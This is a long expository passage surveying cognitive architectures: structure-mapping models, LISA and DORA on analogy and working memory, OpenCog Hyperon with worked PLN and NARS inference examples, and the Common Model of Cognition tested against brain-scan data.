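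Forbus and colleagues accept that hand-written descriptions are a serious problem, which they call *tailorability*. Modellers may choose details that produce the result they want, often without realizing it. Forbus's group therefore gets descriptions from other sources. The physics solutions came from people who had no access to the system's internal workings, and CogSketch describes drawings automatically. Lovett and Forbus used nearly the same method to describe Raven's problems, geometric analogies and an odd-one-out task, so they had not designed it to suit one test. In reply to Hofstadter's group, Forbus and colleagues say their model can describe first, then match, and redescribe only when a match fails.

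These replies answer much of the objection, but people still do some of the describing. *A Structure-Mapping Model of Raven's Progressive Matrices* (Lovett, Forbus and Usher, 2010) states that its model computed all its representations automatically. But according to the 2017 paper, a person has to divide each image into objects before CogSketch can describe it. Deciding what counts as an object is a large part of some visual problems, although the 2017 model can regroup the objects itself.

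More recent work also automates this step. *Hybrid Primal Sketch* (Forbus, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses computer vision programs to find outlines, which CogSketch then treats as drawings. With 500 examples of each handwritten digit, the system recognized 85% of new digits. LeNet-5, a neural network from the 1990s, reached 98% with 1,500 examples of each and 20 passes through them. Analogy did better on pictures from children's colouring books, with only ten examples for each of 19 categories. It reached 37%, against 21% for a neural network that had already learned from other images. Neither network represents current computer vision, so the results show that the system can learn from few examples, but not that it recognizes images well by current standards. The experimenters still chose which vision programs to use for each task.

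Even an automatic description depends on a choice of notation. Weitekamp and MacLellan argue that whether a relation counts as higher-order often depends on how someone happened to write it down. The engine also can't match two statements as wholes unless their parts match at every level. It therefore cannot match the equations 4x + 1 = 3² and 4x + 1 = 9 as wholes, because the 3 and the 2 have no counterparts, and it fails to detect that only the right-hand side has changed. Their program looks only for well-connected matches, without favouring higher-order relations, and still finds most of the deep ones. People may likewise prefer larger connected systems to deeper ones, and Weitekamp and MacLellan suggest that experiments that separate the two preferences could settle the question.

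## LISA and reasoning by analogy in a neural network

The structure-mapping engine processes far more matches at once than people can hold in working memory. John Hummel and Keith Holyoak built LISA (Learning and Inference with Schemas and Analogies) to find analogies within the limits of human working memory, so it should fail on analogies that are too hard for people.

Hummel and Holyoak (1997), in *Distributed Representations of Structure*, start from the idea that human thought is both structured and flexible. It is structured because people keep track of who did what to whom and can recombine familiar parts into new thoughts. It is flexible because people apply old knowledge to situations that match it only in part. Symbolic programs handle structure well but usually lack detailed meanings for their symbols, while distributed networks are good at partial matches but bad at structure.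 LISA is a neural network meant to handle both structure and partial matches.

LISA can match statements of different forms. Given "Abe is tall", "Bill is short" and "Chris is taller than Dean", it matches Abe with Chris and Bill with Dean. Earlier programs could match a statement about one thing only with another statement about one thing. LISA needs only some overlap in meaning. In this case, "tall" shares one feature with the first role of "taller than", and "short" shares one with the second.

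### Who loves whom

If a distributed network only activates its patterns for John, Mary and loving, it represents "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John" in the same way. Keeping track of which person fills which role is the problem of *variable binding*.

One solution is to have a separate unit for each combination of person and role: John as lover, John as beloved, Mary as lover and Mary as beloved. "John loves Mary" then uses the first and last of these units, and "Mary loves John" uses the other two. The network can tell the statements apart, but they share no units even though they involve the same people and the same relation, so what the network learns about John as lover does not carry over to John as beloved.

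LISA uses timing to bind each role in a statement to whoever or whatever fills it. For "John loves Mary", the units for John fire together with the units for the lover role. A moment later, the units for Mary fire together with those for the beloved role, and the two groups continue to take turns. For "Mary loves John", the same units fire, but John's fire with the beloved role's and Mary's with the lover role's. John's pattern is the same in both statements, so the network can generalize across them.

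LISA has four layers of units:

- **Propositions.** One unit stands for the whole statement "John loves Mary".
- **Role bindings.** One unit stands for John as lover and another for Mary as beloved.
- **Roles and objects.** Lover, beloved, John and Mary have a unit each.
- **Semantic units.** These stand for features, such as *human*, *adult* and *male* for John, or *emotion* and *positive* for the lover role.

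Each story has its own units in the top three layers, but all stories share the semantic units. The second layer contains the same kind of combined units that cause trouble in the first solution. LISA needs them for long-term memory because timing can bind units only while they are active. When a statement enters working memory, its role-binding units inhibit each other, so they take turns activating their own roles, objects and features. Hummel and Holyoak point out that people with severe amnesia can lose the ability to store new memories and still reason, which fits a division between lasting and temporary bindings.

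### From two stories to a schema

*Relational Reasoning in a Neurally-plausible Cognitive Architecture* (Hummel and Holyoak, 2003) illustrates the process with two short stories. In the source, Tom loves Sally and has bought a Honda. In the target, Mike loves Emily and has bought a Mazda, and Bill has bought a Toyota. Tom is as similar to Mike as to Bill, and the three cars are equally similar, so features alone do not determine which car corresponds to the Honda.

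1. **The source fires.** "Tom loves Sally" becomes active. Tom's features fire with those of the lover role, and then Sally's fire with those of the beloved role.
2. **The target responds.** Tom's features excite Mike and Bill equally, but the features of loving excite "Mike loves Emily" far more than the statements about buying. It becomes active and suppresses the other two.
3. **LISA learns the matches.** Units that are active at the same time in the two stories gain a positive *mapping connection*. Tom is now connected to Mike, and Sally to Emily. If one unit is active while the other is not, the connection between them becomes negative.
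4. **Early matches guide later ones.** "Tom bought a Honda" fires. Tom now excites Mike directly through their connection, so "Mike bought a Mazda" wins and the Honda maps to the Mazda.
5. **LISA makes an inference.** Suppose the source also says that Tom insured the Honda. Nothing in the target corresponds to insuring, so the learned connections inhibit all the role units there. This inhibition triggers LISA to recruit new units, which connect to whatever is active at the same time: the features of insuring, Mike and the Mazda. The target now includes "Mike insured the Mazda".
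6. **LISA forms a schema.** It builds a third, general description in the same way. Features that Tom and Mike share get activation from both and become about twice as active as features that only one of them has. A new unit copies these strengths, with connections of about 1 to *human*, *adult* and *male* and about 0.5 to everything else. It therefore stands for a man in general, and the schema is about a man who loves a woman, buys a car and insures it.

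LISA retrieves a source from long-term memory by the same process, except that it cannot learn mapping connections until the source is in active memory. This difference lets LISA reproduce a puzzling result from Brian Ross, who taught students to solve probability problems and then gave them new ones. When a new problem had a similar story but people and objects had swapped roles, students recalled the right formula 22 percentage points more often than when the story was different and the roles were neutral. However, they filled in the formula correctly 16 points less often. LISA showed the same reversal because shared features dominate retrieval, while learned connections give more weight to roles during mapping.

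### Why only a few bindings fit

The group of units for each role binding has to fire at a separate time. The number of bindings that fit is the time between one group's bursts divided by the length of a burst. If a burst lasts 25 milliseconds and each group has to fire again within 100 to 150 milliseconds, four to six groups fit. With more, bursts would overlap and mix up who fills which role. Hummel and Holyoak took the range of four to six from recordings in the visual systems of cats and monkeys. It is close to estimates of human working memory capacity, which are about four or five role bindings. "John loves Mary" uses two bindings and "Mary gave John flowers" uses three.

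LISA therefore has to work through a long analogy in small batches. It updates its mapping connections only between batches, so the order matters, and a wrong match early in the process can cause errors in later matches.

Some analogies also require several statements at once. Suppose Abe is taller than Bill and Bill is taller than Charles, while communism is to the left of socialism and socialism is to the left of capitalism. Alone, "Abe is taller than Bill" fits either political statement equally well. LISA found the right matches reliably only when it held both height statements at once, which takes four bindings.

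A harder problem is to match three boys with three dogs using only the pattern of properties they share. Bill is smart and tall, Steve is smart, and Tom is timid and tall. Rover is hungry and friendly, Fido is hungry, and Blackie is frisky and friendly. LISA could solve this reliably only with all ten statements in working memory, more than people can hold. Six of eight students solved it within three minutes, but people seem to do it by noticing that only Steve and Fido have a single property, and then reasoning step by step.

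Mark Keane and colleagues found that people solved the problem faster when Steve and Fido came first in the lists. LISA also solved it while considering one statement at a time, once the modellers had marked the first statement in each list as "first". The simulation shows that a correct first match is enough to solve the problem, but the modellers supplied the clue that led to that match.

The later version of LISA partly sets the order in which statements fire. It favours statements that are important to the current goal, are causally connected to the previous statement, or have not fired recently. But it cannot determine when to consider several statements together, so the modeller has to specify this. This is a serious gap, because success on the harder analogies depends on it.

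### Children, patients and older adults

Graeme Halford and William Wilson tested four-year-olds and five- to six-year-olds on a system of moves around the corners of a square. The children learned the system, then had to work it out again with new symbols. When the moves were clockwise and anticlockwise, nearly all the children succeeded. When they were clockwise and diagonal, the older children did significantly better than the younger ones. The second version is harder because the two moves are not interchangeable, so the learner has to consider them together.

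LISA solved the first version in all 16 runs while processing one statement at a time. On the second version, it succeeded in 2 of 16 runs when it processed one statement at a time, and in 12 of 16 when it processed the first two statements together. These results match the children's if working memory grows at about age five, as Hummel and Holyoak assumed.

LISA can also be tested against the effects of brain damage. *A Neurocomputational Model of Analogical Reasoning and its Breakdown in Frontotemporal Lobar Degeneration* (Morrison, Krawczyk and colleagues, 2004) describes earlier work in which patients with frontal damage did badly on visual puzzles that required them to combine two relations, but did as well as others on puzzles with one relation or none. LISA's account of working memory predicts this kind of difference.

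Morrison and colleagues then gave verbal analogies to seven patients with frontal degeneration, five with temporal degeneration and ten healthy people. One problem was "play is to game as give is to...", with "party" and "take" as the options. Frontal patients had particular trouble with problems like this one, where the wrong answer, "take", is more strongly associated with "give" than the right one. Temporal patients did worse on all types of problem.

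To simulate frontal damage, Morrison and colleagues slowed the learning of mapping connections and weakened the inhibition between units in the target. For temporal damage, they raised the share of lost connections to semantic units from 10% to 75%. LISA reproduced both patterns, and the frontal pattern required both slower learning and weaker inhibition. This is suggestive, but the groups were small and the researchers chose how much damage to simulate. *Context, cortex, and associations* states that the exact role of the prefrontal cortex in analogy is unknown. It presents a neural network that learns relations from examples and also does worse overall after simulated temporal damage. The temporal result therefore provides little support for LISA's method of binding in particular.

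*Relational Integration, Inhibition, and Analogical Reasoning in Older Adults* (Viskontas, Morrison and colleagues, 2004) compared groups with average ages of 20, 50 and 75. Participants saw two pairs of cartoon people and judged whether the pairs had the same relations, for example whether both pairs differed in height. They had to consider one to four traits. Additional traits slowed the middle-aged and older groups more than the young group.

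In LISA, weaker inhibition can produce this effect. Role bindings are active at different times because they inhibit each other, so with less inhibition fewer of them can stay separate. Irrelevant traits also become harder to suppress. Viskontas and colleagues set inhibition at 1.0, 0.7 and 0.6 for the three age groups, and LISA then accounted for 96% of the variation in average response times.

The accuracy results fit the theory less well. Older people made more errors regardless of how many traits were relevant, but the gap between the age groups did not widen significantly as that number rose. And since inhibition affects several parts of LISA at once, the close fit to response times does not show that people slow down because they lose role bindings.

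### How DORA learns relations

LISA needs someone to provide its roles and their features. Its successor, DORA (Discovery of Relations by Analogy), learns them from examples that contain no relations. It compares objects, strengthens the features they share, and stores the result as a role that it can bind to other objects. It then combines roles that occur together, such as being further left and being further right, into a relation such as *left of*.

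In *A Theory of Relation Learning and Cross-Domain Generalization*, Doumas, Puebla and colleagues (2022) tested a model that combines LISA and DORA on two video games. In Breakout, the player moves a paddle sideways along the bottom of the screen to hit a ball at bricks. In Pong, the paddle moves up and down at the side, and the aim is to get the ball past an opponent. The model learned relations from simple images and used reinforcement learning to identify which ones mattered for play. It could transfer what it had learned from one game to the other on its first attempt.

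The transfer works because a rule such as "if the paddle is left of the ball, move it right" does not depend on particular positions. By analogy, it becomes the Pong rule "if the paddle is below the ball, move it up." Breakout and Pong are closely related games, though, so this is a modest test of transfer between different areas of knowledge.

Doumas and colleagues contrast this with a neural network from 2017 that answered questions about whether two objects were the same. Its training examples included squares and the colour cyan, but never a cyan square. When researchers tested it on such new combinations, its accuracy fell to chance. This is a weakness of an early network, and it does not show what later, much larger models can do.

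*Individual Differences in Relational Learning and Analogical Reasoning* uses DORA and LISA together to study how children's reasoning changes over time. It varies the level of inhibition, which represents the maturing brain, and the number of opportunities to learn. Varying both is more realistic than explaining development by memory size alone, since older children also know more relations.

### Whether the brain binds by timing

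Hummel and Holyoak called binding by synchrony controversial, citing recordings from the visual and frontal cortex that supported it and work that disputed it. More recent evidence shows that the brain uses timing to carry some information. *Fluid Intelligence Emerges from Representing Relations* (2022) describes how neurons in a rat's hippocampus fire one after another within a slower rhythm to encode successive steps along a route. In another study, a monkey remembered two pictures in the right order only when signals in its frontal cortex followed that order. These results make LISA's mechanism more plausible, but they concern places and sequences and do not show that the brain uses timing to distinguish roles such as lover and beloved.

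Paul Smolensky's *tensor products* are another way to bind a role to its filler. They multiply each element of one pattern by each element of the other, which is a distributed version of having a unit for each combination. Hummel and Holyoak object that the code for John as lover may still have little in common with the code for John as beloved, and that the better such codes bind, the less similarity they preserve.

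LISA's memory limit is not a reason to prefer one of these methods over another, because STAR, Halford's model of analogy, has a limit too. STAR uses tensor products, so each additional role multiplies the number of units. With patterns of ten units, two dimensions need 100 units and four need 10,000. Hummel and Holyoak claim that a binding signal must be separate from how active a unit is, and that any realistic signal of this kind will have a limited capacity, but they do not insist on synchrony. DORA can also bind a role to its filler by having them fire one after the other. If neuroscientists ruled out synchrony, the general theory could still be true, but the calculation of four to six bindings would lose its basis.

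Forbus, Liang and Rabkina (2017) argue that human cognition requires structured descriptions and that distributed representations are not sufficient to explain it. This objection is stronger against ordinary neural networks than against LISA, whose top three layers are structured descriptions. LISA also depends on its distributed layer to find matches, so it cannot match two stories that have the same structure but no features in common.

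### A partial architecture

LISA models relational reasoning and the memory it requires. It cannot perceive or act, and it has no drives to give it goals. The modeller writes each story as a set of statements, decides how important each statement is, and chooses the features. LISA is therefore as open as Companion to the criticism that people have done part of the work in advance. Hummel and Holyoak described their own features as very informal, and most of their first simulations used very small examples.

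Hummel and Holyoak expected perception to be easy to add to LISA, because its upper layers work much like those of Hummel's earlier model of how people recognize objects. They have made one connection to perception, for problems such as "X is larger than Y, and Y is larger than Z". People seem to solve these by imagining the items in a row and reading off the answer. They gave LISA a separate module that does this with routines borrowed from the vision model. The combination fitted Robert Sternberg's data on such problems better than Sternberg's own mathematical model did.

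## OpenCog and many reasoning methods over one shared graph

LISA explains one ability with one mechanism. Ben Goertzel doubts that any single mechanism can produce general intelligence, which he defined in 1991 as the ability to achieve complex goals in complex environments. His project, OpenCog, therefore runs logical reasoning, simulated evolution, pattern search and several other methods on one shared store of knowledge.

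### The argument for cognitive synergy

Any general problem-solving method eventually faces more possibilities than it can search. If a logical reasoner has 20 possible steps at each point, it has 3.2 million ways to take five of them. Goertzel (2017), in *Toward a Formal Model of Cognitive Synergy*, argues that a mind has separate kinds of memory for facts, procedures, experiences, goals and what deserves attention. Each kind needs its own way of creating knowledge, and each way can lead to too many possibilities to search. But because the methods search differently, one may find a short path to a solution where another would have to search through millions of long ones. Goertzel calls it *cognitive synergy* when methods help each other past such obstacles.

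When Soar gets stuck, it runs the same kind of search again in a substate. Goertzel wants OpenCog to switch to a different method instead and pass the unfinished work to it.

The handover distinguishes this idea from simply giving a program a set of tools. In Goertzel, Bogdanov and colleagues (2023), *OpenCog Hyperon*, Alexey Potapov, one of the main developers, illustrates the difference with two copies of the game-playing program MuZero on two boards, where the moves on one board have to fit those on the other. Potapov argues that a language model that can only call the two programs cannot coordinate them, because it has no access to how either one represents its game. Methods that share a representation could use each other's partial results.

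Goertzel conjectures that methods work best together when they are similar, but not too similar. Two methods that work in nearly the same way will fail on the same problems, and two with nothing in common can't use each other's intermediate results. *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (2021) adds that specialized methods have to develop under limits on energy, space and time, and still have access to each other's internal states.

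### One graph for all knowledge

OpenCog grew out of two earlier systems. The first, Webmind, was an attempt in the late 1990s to run many pattern-recognizing agents across the internet. Its successor, Novamente, put the knowledge in one central store, and in 2008 the team released much of its code as OpenCog. *CogPrime* is the main design for a mind that Goertzel and his colleagues have pursued on this software. They found the original OpenCog hard to use and scale up, and much slower than neural-network software when they tried to combine the two. Around 2020 they began to rebuild it almost from scratch as *OpenCog Hyperon*.

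The central store is the *AtomSpace*, a graph of nodes and links, both called *Atoms*. A node can stand for a ball, a person or a concept. A link can join any number of Atoms, including other links, so the graph can represent "Ana believes that the ball is under the sofa" by linking Ana to a whole statement. Atoms also carry numbers, such as a statement's probability and its current importance.

In CogPrime, the AtomSpace holds both facts and procedures, which Soar and ACT-R store separately. Working memory is also part of the AtomSpace and consists of the Atoms whose short-term importance is above a threshold.

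Several processes read and change this graph:

- **Probabilistic logic networks (PLN)** draw uncertain conclusions from uncertain statements.
- **Economic attention allocation (ECAN)** treats importance as a currency. An Atom earns importance when a process finds it useful, passes some to its neighbours, and pays rent while it stays in working memory.
- **MOSES** evolves small programs. It starts with a simple one, tries out variations and keeps those that do best.
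- **Pattern mining** searches the graph for combinations that occur surprisingly often.
- **Concept blending and clustering** create new concepts from existing ones.

Hyperon adds a programming language, *MeTTa*, whose programs are part of the AtomSpace. Its basic operation is to match a pattern and write out a result. Suppose the graph contains "Sam is a frog", "Tom is a cat" and "Sophia is a robot". A program that looks for "*x* is a robot" and writes "I know *x* the robot" matches the third statement and produces "I know Sophia the robot".

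Potapov explains that an existing language such as Python would not do because a system that reasons over a graph cannot inspect code written in it. A MeTTa program is made of Atoms, so other processes can inspect it, reason about it or rewrite it. Goertzel had long thought that AI researchers should resist the temptation to invent a new language, since some had spent most of their careers on the language instead of on intelligence. He made an exception because the team had already built prototypes elsewhere and knew what it needed.

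### One goal through the system

Suppose a virtual dog has the goal of pleasing its owner, Ana, who has just thrown something behind the sofa. In CogPrime, the goal is an Atom with high importance. ECAN spreads some of this importance to Atoms linked with Ana, throwing and praise, which brings them into working memory. The other processes then work mainly on these Atoms instead of on everything the dog has stored.

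PLN infers that Ana will probably praise the dog for bringing the object back, so fetching it becomes a subgoal. PLN then searches for a chain of statements that leads from the dog's position to having the object in its mouth. The dog has never fetched anything from behind furniture, so every chain is either long or very uncertain, and PLN cannot proceed.

MOSES can start from what PLN has found, such as the first steps towards the sofa. It generates variations in which the dog goes round the left end, round the right end or underneath, and tests them in a simulation, which is easier than trying them in the room. If none works well, pattern mining may supply a better starting point, for example by finding that the dog's past successes in tight spaces mostly began with pushing something aside. Blending could combine "tight space" and "furniture" into a new concept for PLN to reason about.

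Action selection then picks the most promising program, and the dog carries it out. Ana's response becomes new evidence in the graph. The Atoms involved gain importance, and links form between those that were important at the same time, so the dog will attend to the relevant Atoms sooner next time. Reasoning and concept formation also run in the background without a particular goal.

### An uncertain inference in PLN

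The dog's belief about praise shows how PLN works. Let A be the things Ana throws, B toys, and C the things she praises the dog for bringing back. The dog's experience suggests these figures:

- 80% of the things she throws are toys, so P(B|A) = 0.8.
- She praises the dog for 90% of toys, so P(C|B) = 0.9.
- Half of all the objects in the house are toys, so P(B) = 0.5.
- She praises the dog for 60% of all objects, so P(C) = 0.6.

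PLN's standard deduction rule is

P(C|A) = P(B|A) × P(C|B) + (1 − P(B|A)) × (P(C) − P(B) × P(C|B)) / (1 − P(B))

The first part covers the thrown objects that are toys and equals 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. The second part covers the other 20% of thrown objects. Toys that earn praise make up 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 of all objects, which leaves 0.15 for praised objects that are not toys. Half of all objects are not toys, so the dog earns praise for 0.15 / 0.5 = 30% of them. The second part is therefore 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06, and P(C|A) is 0.72 + 0.06 = 0.78.

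The rule assumes that the toys Ana throws are typical toys and that the other things she throws are typical non-toys. If she mostly throws broken toys towards the bin, 0.78 is far too high. The four figures alone do not rule this out. If she throws one object in twenty, they are compatible with any answer from 0 to 1.

In *PLN and NARS Often Yield Similar strength × confidence Given Highly Uncertain Term Probabilities*, Goertzel (2024) accepts that the assumption is crude and gives an alternative rule that treats concepts as circles in a space of features. With the same figures for the two links, this rule gives 0.72. PLN lets its users choose the rule that suits the data, but someone, or some other part of the system, then has to determine which assumption fits.

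### NARS and the amount of evidence

Pei Wang, who worked with Goertzel on Novamente, designed the Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System (NARS) to use a single reasoning process for learning, planning and other tasks, whereas CogPrime uses several methods. Wang assumes that a mind's knowledge and resources are always insufficient. NARS therefore treats no belief as an axiom, since new evidence may overturn any of them, and it has to divide limited time among more questions than it can finish.

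Each statement in NARS has two numbers. The *frequency*, f, is the share of the evidence that supports it. The *confidence*, c, reflects how much evidence there is:

c = n / (n + k)

where n is the number of observations and k is a constant, often 1. A single observation gives a confidence of 0.5, and ten give 0.91. Confidence never reaches 1, because more evidence is always possible.

Suppose the dog has seen Ana throw ten things, eight of them toys, and has brought her ten toys and earned praise for nine. The frequencies are 0.8 and 0.9, and both confidences are 0.91. In the version of NARS that Goertzel describes, the conclusion that thrown things earn praise has these values:

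f = f₁f₂ / (f₁ + f₂ − f₁f₂) = 0.72 / 0.98 = 0.73

c = c₁c₂ × (f₁ + f₂ − f₁f₂) = 0.83 × 0.98 = 0.81

A confidence of 0.81 is what about four direct observations would give. The dog has made twenty observations, but none of them was of Ana praising it for bringing back something she had thrown, so the conclusion is weaker than either premise. (Wang's later formulas are simpler and more cautious. The frequency is f₁f₂ and the confidence f₁f₂c₁c₂, here 0.72 and 0.60.)

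NARS does not use the overall share of toys or of praised objects, so its answer would stay the same if Ana praised the dog for 90% of all objects instead of 60%. PLN's answer would rise from 0.78 to 0.90. PLN can therefore use background knowledge that NARS ignores, but it needs that knowledge to be reliable. Such figures also depend on context. In Goertzel's example, cats are more common than hydrogen atoms as a topic of everyday life, but much less common in cosmic physics. Most of these probabilities will themselves come from inference, so an error in one can affect many later conclusions.

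Goertzel finds that the two systems often give nearly the same product of strength and confidence when the overall shares are very uncertain. In the dog's case, the simplified form of PLN gives a strength of 0.72 and a confidence of about 0.83, and the product is 0.60 in both systems. For deduction, the agreement follows from the formulas. The agreement depends on simplifying PLN for this special case, and it disappears when the overall shares are well known. Goertzel has not yet run the large simulations that would test it more widely.

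According to Hyperon's *About MeTTa NARS*, OpenCog's developers have written a version of the rival system NARS in MeTTa, for reasoning from an agent's own experience. This fits Goertzel's general approach, in which a competing theory can become one more method working on the graph.

### Virtual pets, robots and genes

OpenCog's project page lists a real predecessor of the virtual dog, a chatbot in the form of a virtual dog that plays fetch. It also lists work on Hanson Robotics' humanoid robots, financial systems, genetics and predicting risk from doctors' notes. The list shows that people have used the software in varied ways, but it includes no results. It classes the work on doctors' notes as machine learning, so success there would be evidence for a learning program rather than a whole mind.

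It is also hard to tell how much OpenCog contributes to the robots that use it. Goertzel and colleagues report that in 2023 Grace, a robot for the care of older people, used general-purpose language models and specially trained neural networks for much of its dialogue, and the original OpenCog for some aspects of meaning and memory. We would therefore learn little about OpenCog from a good conversation with Grace unless someone compared Grace with the same robot without OpenCog.

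Rejuve Biotech studies fruit flies that live five to eight times as long as ordinary ones. Its researchers have analysed the flies' DNA and want to use PLN to infer which causes of their long life might also apply to humans. They chose PLN because there is too little data for the usual machine-learning methods. This is a sensible use of uncertain logic, but it was still experimental in 2023. The team had also loaded a large fruit-fly database into a version of the AtomSpace that runs across several computers, which tests storage but not reasoning.

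### Hyperon in 2025 and 2026

In 2023 Goertzel and colleagues wrote that Hyperon was at a "pre-alpha" stage and lacked many aspects of intelligence that an ordinary one-year-old has. They expected an alpha version around the end of March 2024. The first public release, Hyperon Alpha 1, came in November 2025.

The ASI Alliance, a group that includes Goertzel's organization SingularityNET, announced it with "extremely fast and scalable versions" of the AtomSpace and MeTTa. The announcement contains no speed measurements, but it says Hyperon was already fast on tasks that involve a lot of pattern matching over sparse data, and that later modules would extend this to denser data, which matters for neural networks. When a forum user, Sandra (2025), asked what the release covered, a project representative listed several versions of the AtomSpace and several MeTTa interpreters. One of these AtomSpace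 versions, MORK, holds the graph in main memory and, according to Hyperon's *About MORK (MORKL and MM2)*, is meant to make very large computations practical.

Developers could therefore use Hyperon in late 2025 to store a graph, search it for patterns and run programs that rewrite it. CogPrime needs these foundations, but they are not a working CogPrime, just as a fast rule matcher is not a Soar agent that can fly a plane.

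*Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023) describes a planned "Neural Space" that would let MeTTa programs query a language model the same way they query the AtomSpace. In December 2025, MEXC's *SingularityNET Reveals Unified Framework for AGI With Hyperon and PRIMUS* reported on a white paper in which Goertzel sets out PRIMUS, a successor to CogPrime. PRIMUS keeps CogPrime's division between pursuing goals and background thinking. Knowt's *Hyperon AGI and ASI Whitepaper Study Notes* mention pilot projects in games, robotics, biology and mathematics, but give no scores for them.

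OmegaClaw is closer to a working agent. In *Seeding RSI Toward ASI*, Goertzel describes it as a language model in a control loop, connected to knowledge graphs in the AtomSpace and to programs that reason over them. He says the graphs give it more episodic and long-term memory, and more sense of self, than an ordinary coding agent has. He suggests telling it to download 25 of his papers, turn them into code and extend itself. He thinks this process could contain the seeds of general intelligence, though he calls OmegaClaw "not yet an AGI". Because OmegaClaw includes a language model, it is hard to tell how much Hyperon contributes. Researchers could test this by giving the same tasks to the same model with an ordinary text memory.

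### The missing measurements of synergy

Goertzel has proposed a way to measure synergy between processes. It assigns four numbers between 0 and 1 to each situation that a process might bring about: how well the situation would serve the system's goals, how likely the process is to bring it about, and how much evidence supports each of these two estimates. Multiplying the four numbers gives a score for each situation. The highest score is the process's confidence that it can make progress, and 1 minus this is how stuck it is. For example, if the highest-scoring situation has values of 0.9, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.5, its score is 0.18 and the process is 0.82 stuck. Two processes have high synergy if, in many situations, one is stuck and the other is not.

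The 2017 paper that defines this index reports no value for any real system. Goertzel calls his arguments about synergy in CogPrime "hand-wavy" and says that nobody had systematically tested whether clustering and blending help each other. The software of the time also did not consistently choose its steps the way the theory assumes.

Even a high value on the index would be weak evidence that the methods help each other. If PLN could always make progress and MOSES never could, exactly one of them would be stuck in every situation, even though MOSES contributed nothing. Goertzel states a better criterion as a conjecture in the same paper. Translating a problem from one method's terms into another's, solving it there and translating the answer back should often take much less computation than solving it with the first method alone. An experiment could check this by switching off one method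 at a time and giving its computing time to the others. Counting the mental functions a design covers is not enough, because a design can have a part for every function without the parts helping each other.

Goertzel and two colleagues once merged CogPrime with LIDA and several other designs into a "generic architecture" for human-like minds. *Towards a Category-theoretic Comparative Framework for Artificial General Intelligence* (de los Riscos, Corbacho and Arbib, 2026) reports that John Laird, Christian Lebiere and Paul Rosenbloom, who design other architectures, thought this work assembled disparate pieces more than it identified what the designs had in common. Goertzel could answer that he was aiming for completeness, since in his theory the pieces matter because they differ, but that answer depends on evidence that they work better together.

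The developers' main reply is that synergy needs all the processes to run at the same time on one large graph, which the original OpenCog was too slow and awkward to support. Goertzel also admits that the project has "pretty much failed" to attract a large community of developers, so few outsiders have been able to test the idea. Both points help explain why the measurements are missing, but neither is a reason to expect good results. Alpha 1 has a faster graph, which could be used for the comparison once reasoning, evolution and attention all work on it together.

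## Where the designs agree and differ on how knowledge is represented

In 2017 John Laird, Christian Lebiere and Paul Rosenbloom set out what ACT-R, Soar and Rosenbloom's later architecture, Sigma, had in common. They first called this description the Standard Model of the Mind, after the standard model of particle physics, and later renamed it the *Common Model of Cognition*. It is a description rather than a program that can be run. *A Proposal for Extending the Common Model of Cognition to Emotion* (Rosenbloom, Laird and colleagues, 2024) calls the model "radically incomplete" because it contains only what researchers can agree that a humanlike mind must have.

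### The Common Model of Cognition

The Common Model has five parts: working memory, procedural memory, declarative memory, perception and motor control. Working memory is at the centre and holds the current situation and goals. Procedural memory can read all of working memory, while the other three parts exchange information with it through buffers. In each cycle, which takes about 50 milliseconds in people, procedural memory selects one action. The action changes working memory, which may start a memory retrieval or a movement, or redirect perception. The parts run in parallel, but thought proceeds in steps because each cycle allows only one action.

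Sixteen assumptions fill in the details. For example, long-term memories hold symbols with numbers attached, which record things like how recently the system used a fact, and learning happens gradually as a side effect of other processing. The most ambitious claim, as Laird puts it, is that complex thought arises from sequences of these simple cycles, without extra modules for planning, language or *metacognition* (thinking about one's own thinking). To plan a journey, such a mind would imagine one route in working memory, judge it and then imagine another, using the same cycle that it uses to make tea.

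Clarion and OpenCog both conflict with this claim. Clarion has a whole subsystem for monitoring the others, and OpenCog gives each kind of memory its own way of creating knowledge. The Common Model therefore describes one family of designs, whose three members are not independent. Rosenbloom helped to build Soar before he started Sigma, and Soar took its method of ranking memories from ACT-R. Agreement among the three is weaker evidence than agreement between unrelated projects would be. In *Two Problems Afflicting the Search for a Standard Model of the Mind*, Bello and Bringsjord also question the standard of evidence for the claim that architectures are converging.

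*Towards a Comprehensive Standard Model of Human-like Minds* (2017), by Companion's developers, accepts that AI research needs a unifying framework but raises a different concern, that adopting one too early could shut out promising approaches. It also argues that the comparison with physics is misleading, because symmetry laws help make the physicists' model predictive, while researchers on the mind have no such laws and no agreed level of detail at which to list the mind's parts.

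### Sigma's single graph

Sigma fits the Common Model's outline but represents knowledge quite differently from Soar. It uses a *graphical model*, a network that describes how uncertain quantities depend on each other. Sigma passes messages along the network's links to work out probabilities for the quantities it has not observed. A strict rule is a special case in which the probabilities are all 0 or 1.

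Suppose a robot's camera gives an 80% chance that an object is a book and a 20% chance that it is a box. The robot's rules are that books go on the shelf and boxes go in the cupboard. A single graph combines the uncertain perception and the strict rules directly, giving an 80% chance that the shelf is the right place. A typical Soar agent would first settle on "book" or "box" and then apply the matching rule.

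This uniformity made it hard to add Soar's way of learning rules to Sigma. Rosenbloom struggled with the problem for years and never found quite enough guidance in the architecture on how to solve it. Soar's method depends on tracing which rule produced which symbol, and Laird notes that in Sigma the symbols are only implicit and are mixed with the numbers.

### A test against brain activity

Andrea Stocco and colleagues tested the Common Model in 2021 with brain scans of people doing a range of tasks. *The Structured Mind at Rest* (Sibert, Hake and Stocco, 2022) describes that test and extends it to people at rest. Both studies used the Human Connectome Project, a large collection of scans of healthy young adults.

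The researchers matched each part of the Common Model to a part of the brain. Working memory went with the prefrontal cortex, procedural memory with the basal ganglia and declarative memory with areas of the temporal lobe, while perception and action went with the visual and motor areas. Each arrow in the model then became a prediction that activity in one region influences activity in another. The calculation uses the equation

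dy/dt = Ay + Cx

where y is the activity of the five regions, dy/dt is how fast it changes, and x is the input from outside. A holds the strengths of the connections between regions, and C holds the effect of the input on each region. Different architectures allow different connections in A. The researchers estimated the strengths for each person and compared how well each architecture explained the scans, with a penalty for complexity.

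The resting test had six rival architectures, all with the same five regions. In three, every region communicated only with a central hub, which was the prefrontal cortex, the basal ganglia or the temporal lobe. The other three were hierarchies from perception to action, with the basal ganglia at different points.

The Common Model had already fitted the task data better than its rivals, on tasks including language, mathematics, decisions and social judgments. For the resting test, Sibert and colleagues used 28 minutes of scans from each of 168 people. There was no task to supply the input x, so they used eight slow waves and let each wave drive every region. This made the test harder for all the architectures, because the waves could account for activity in a region without any connections between regions.

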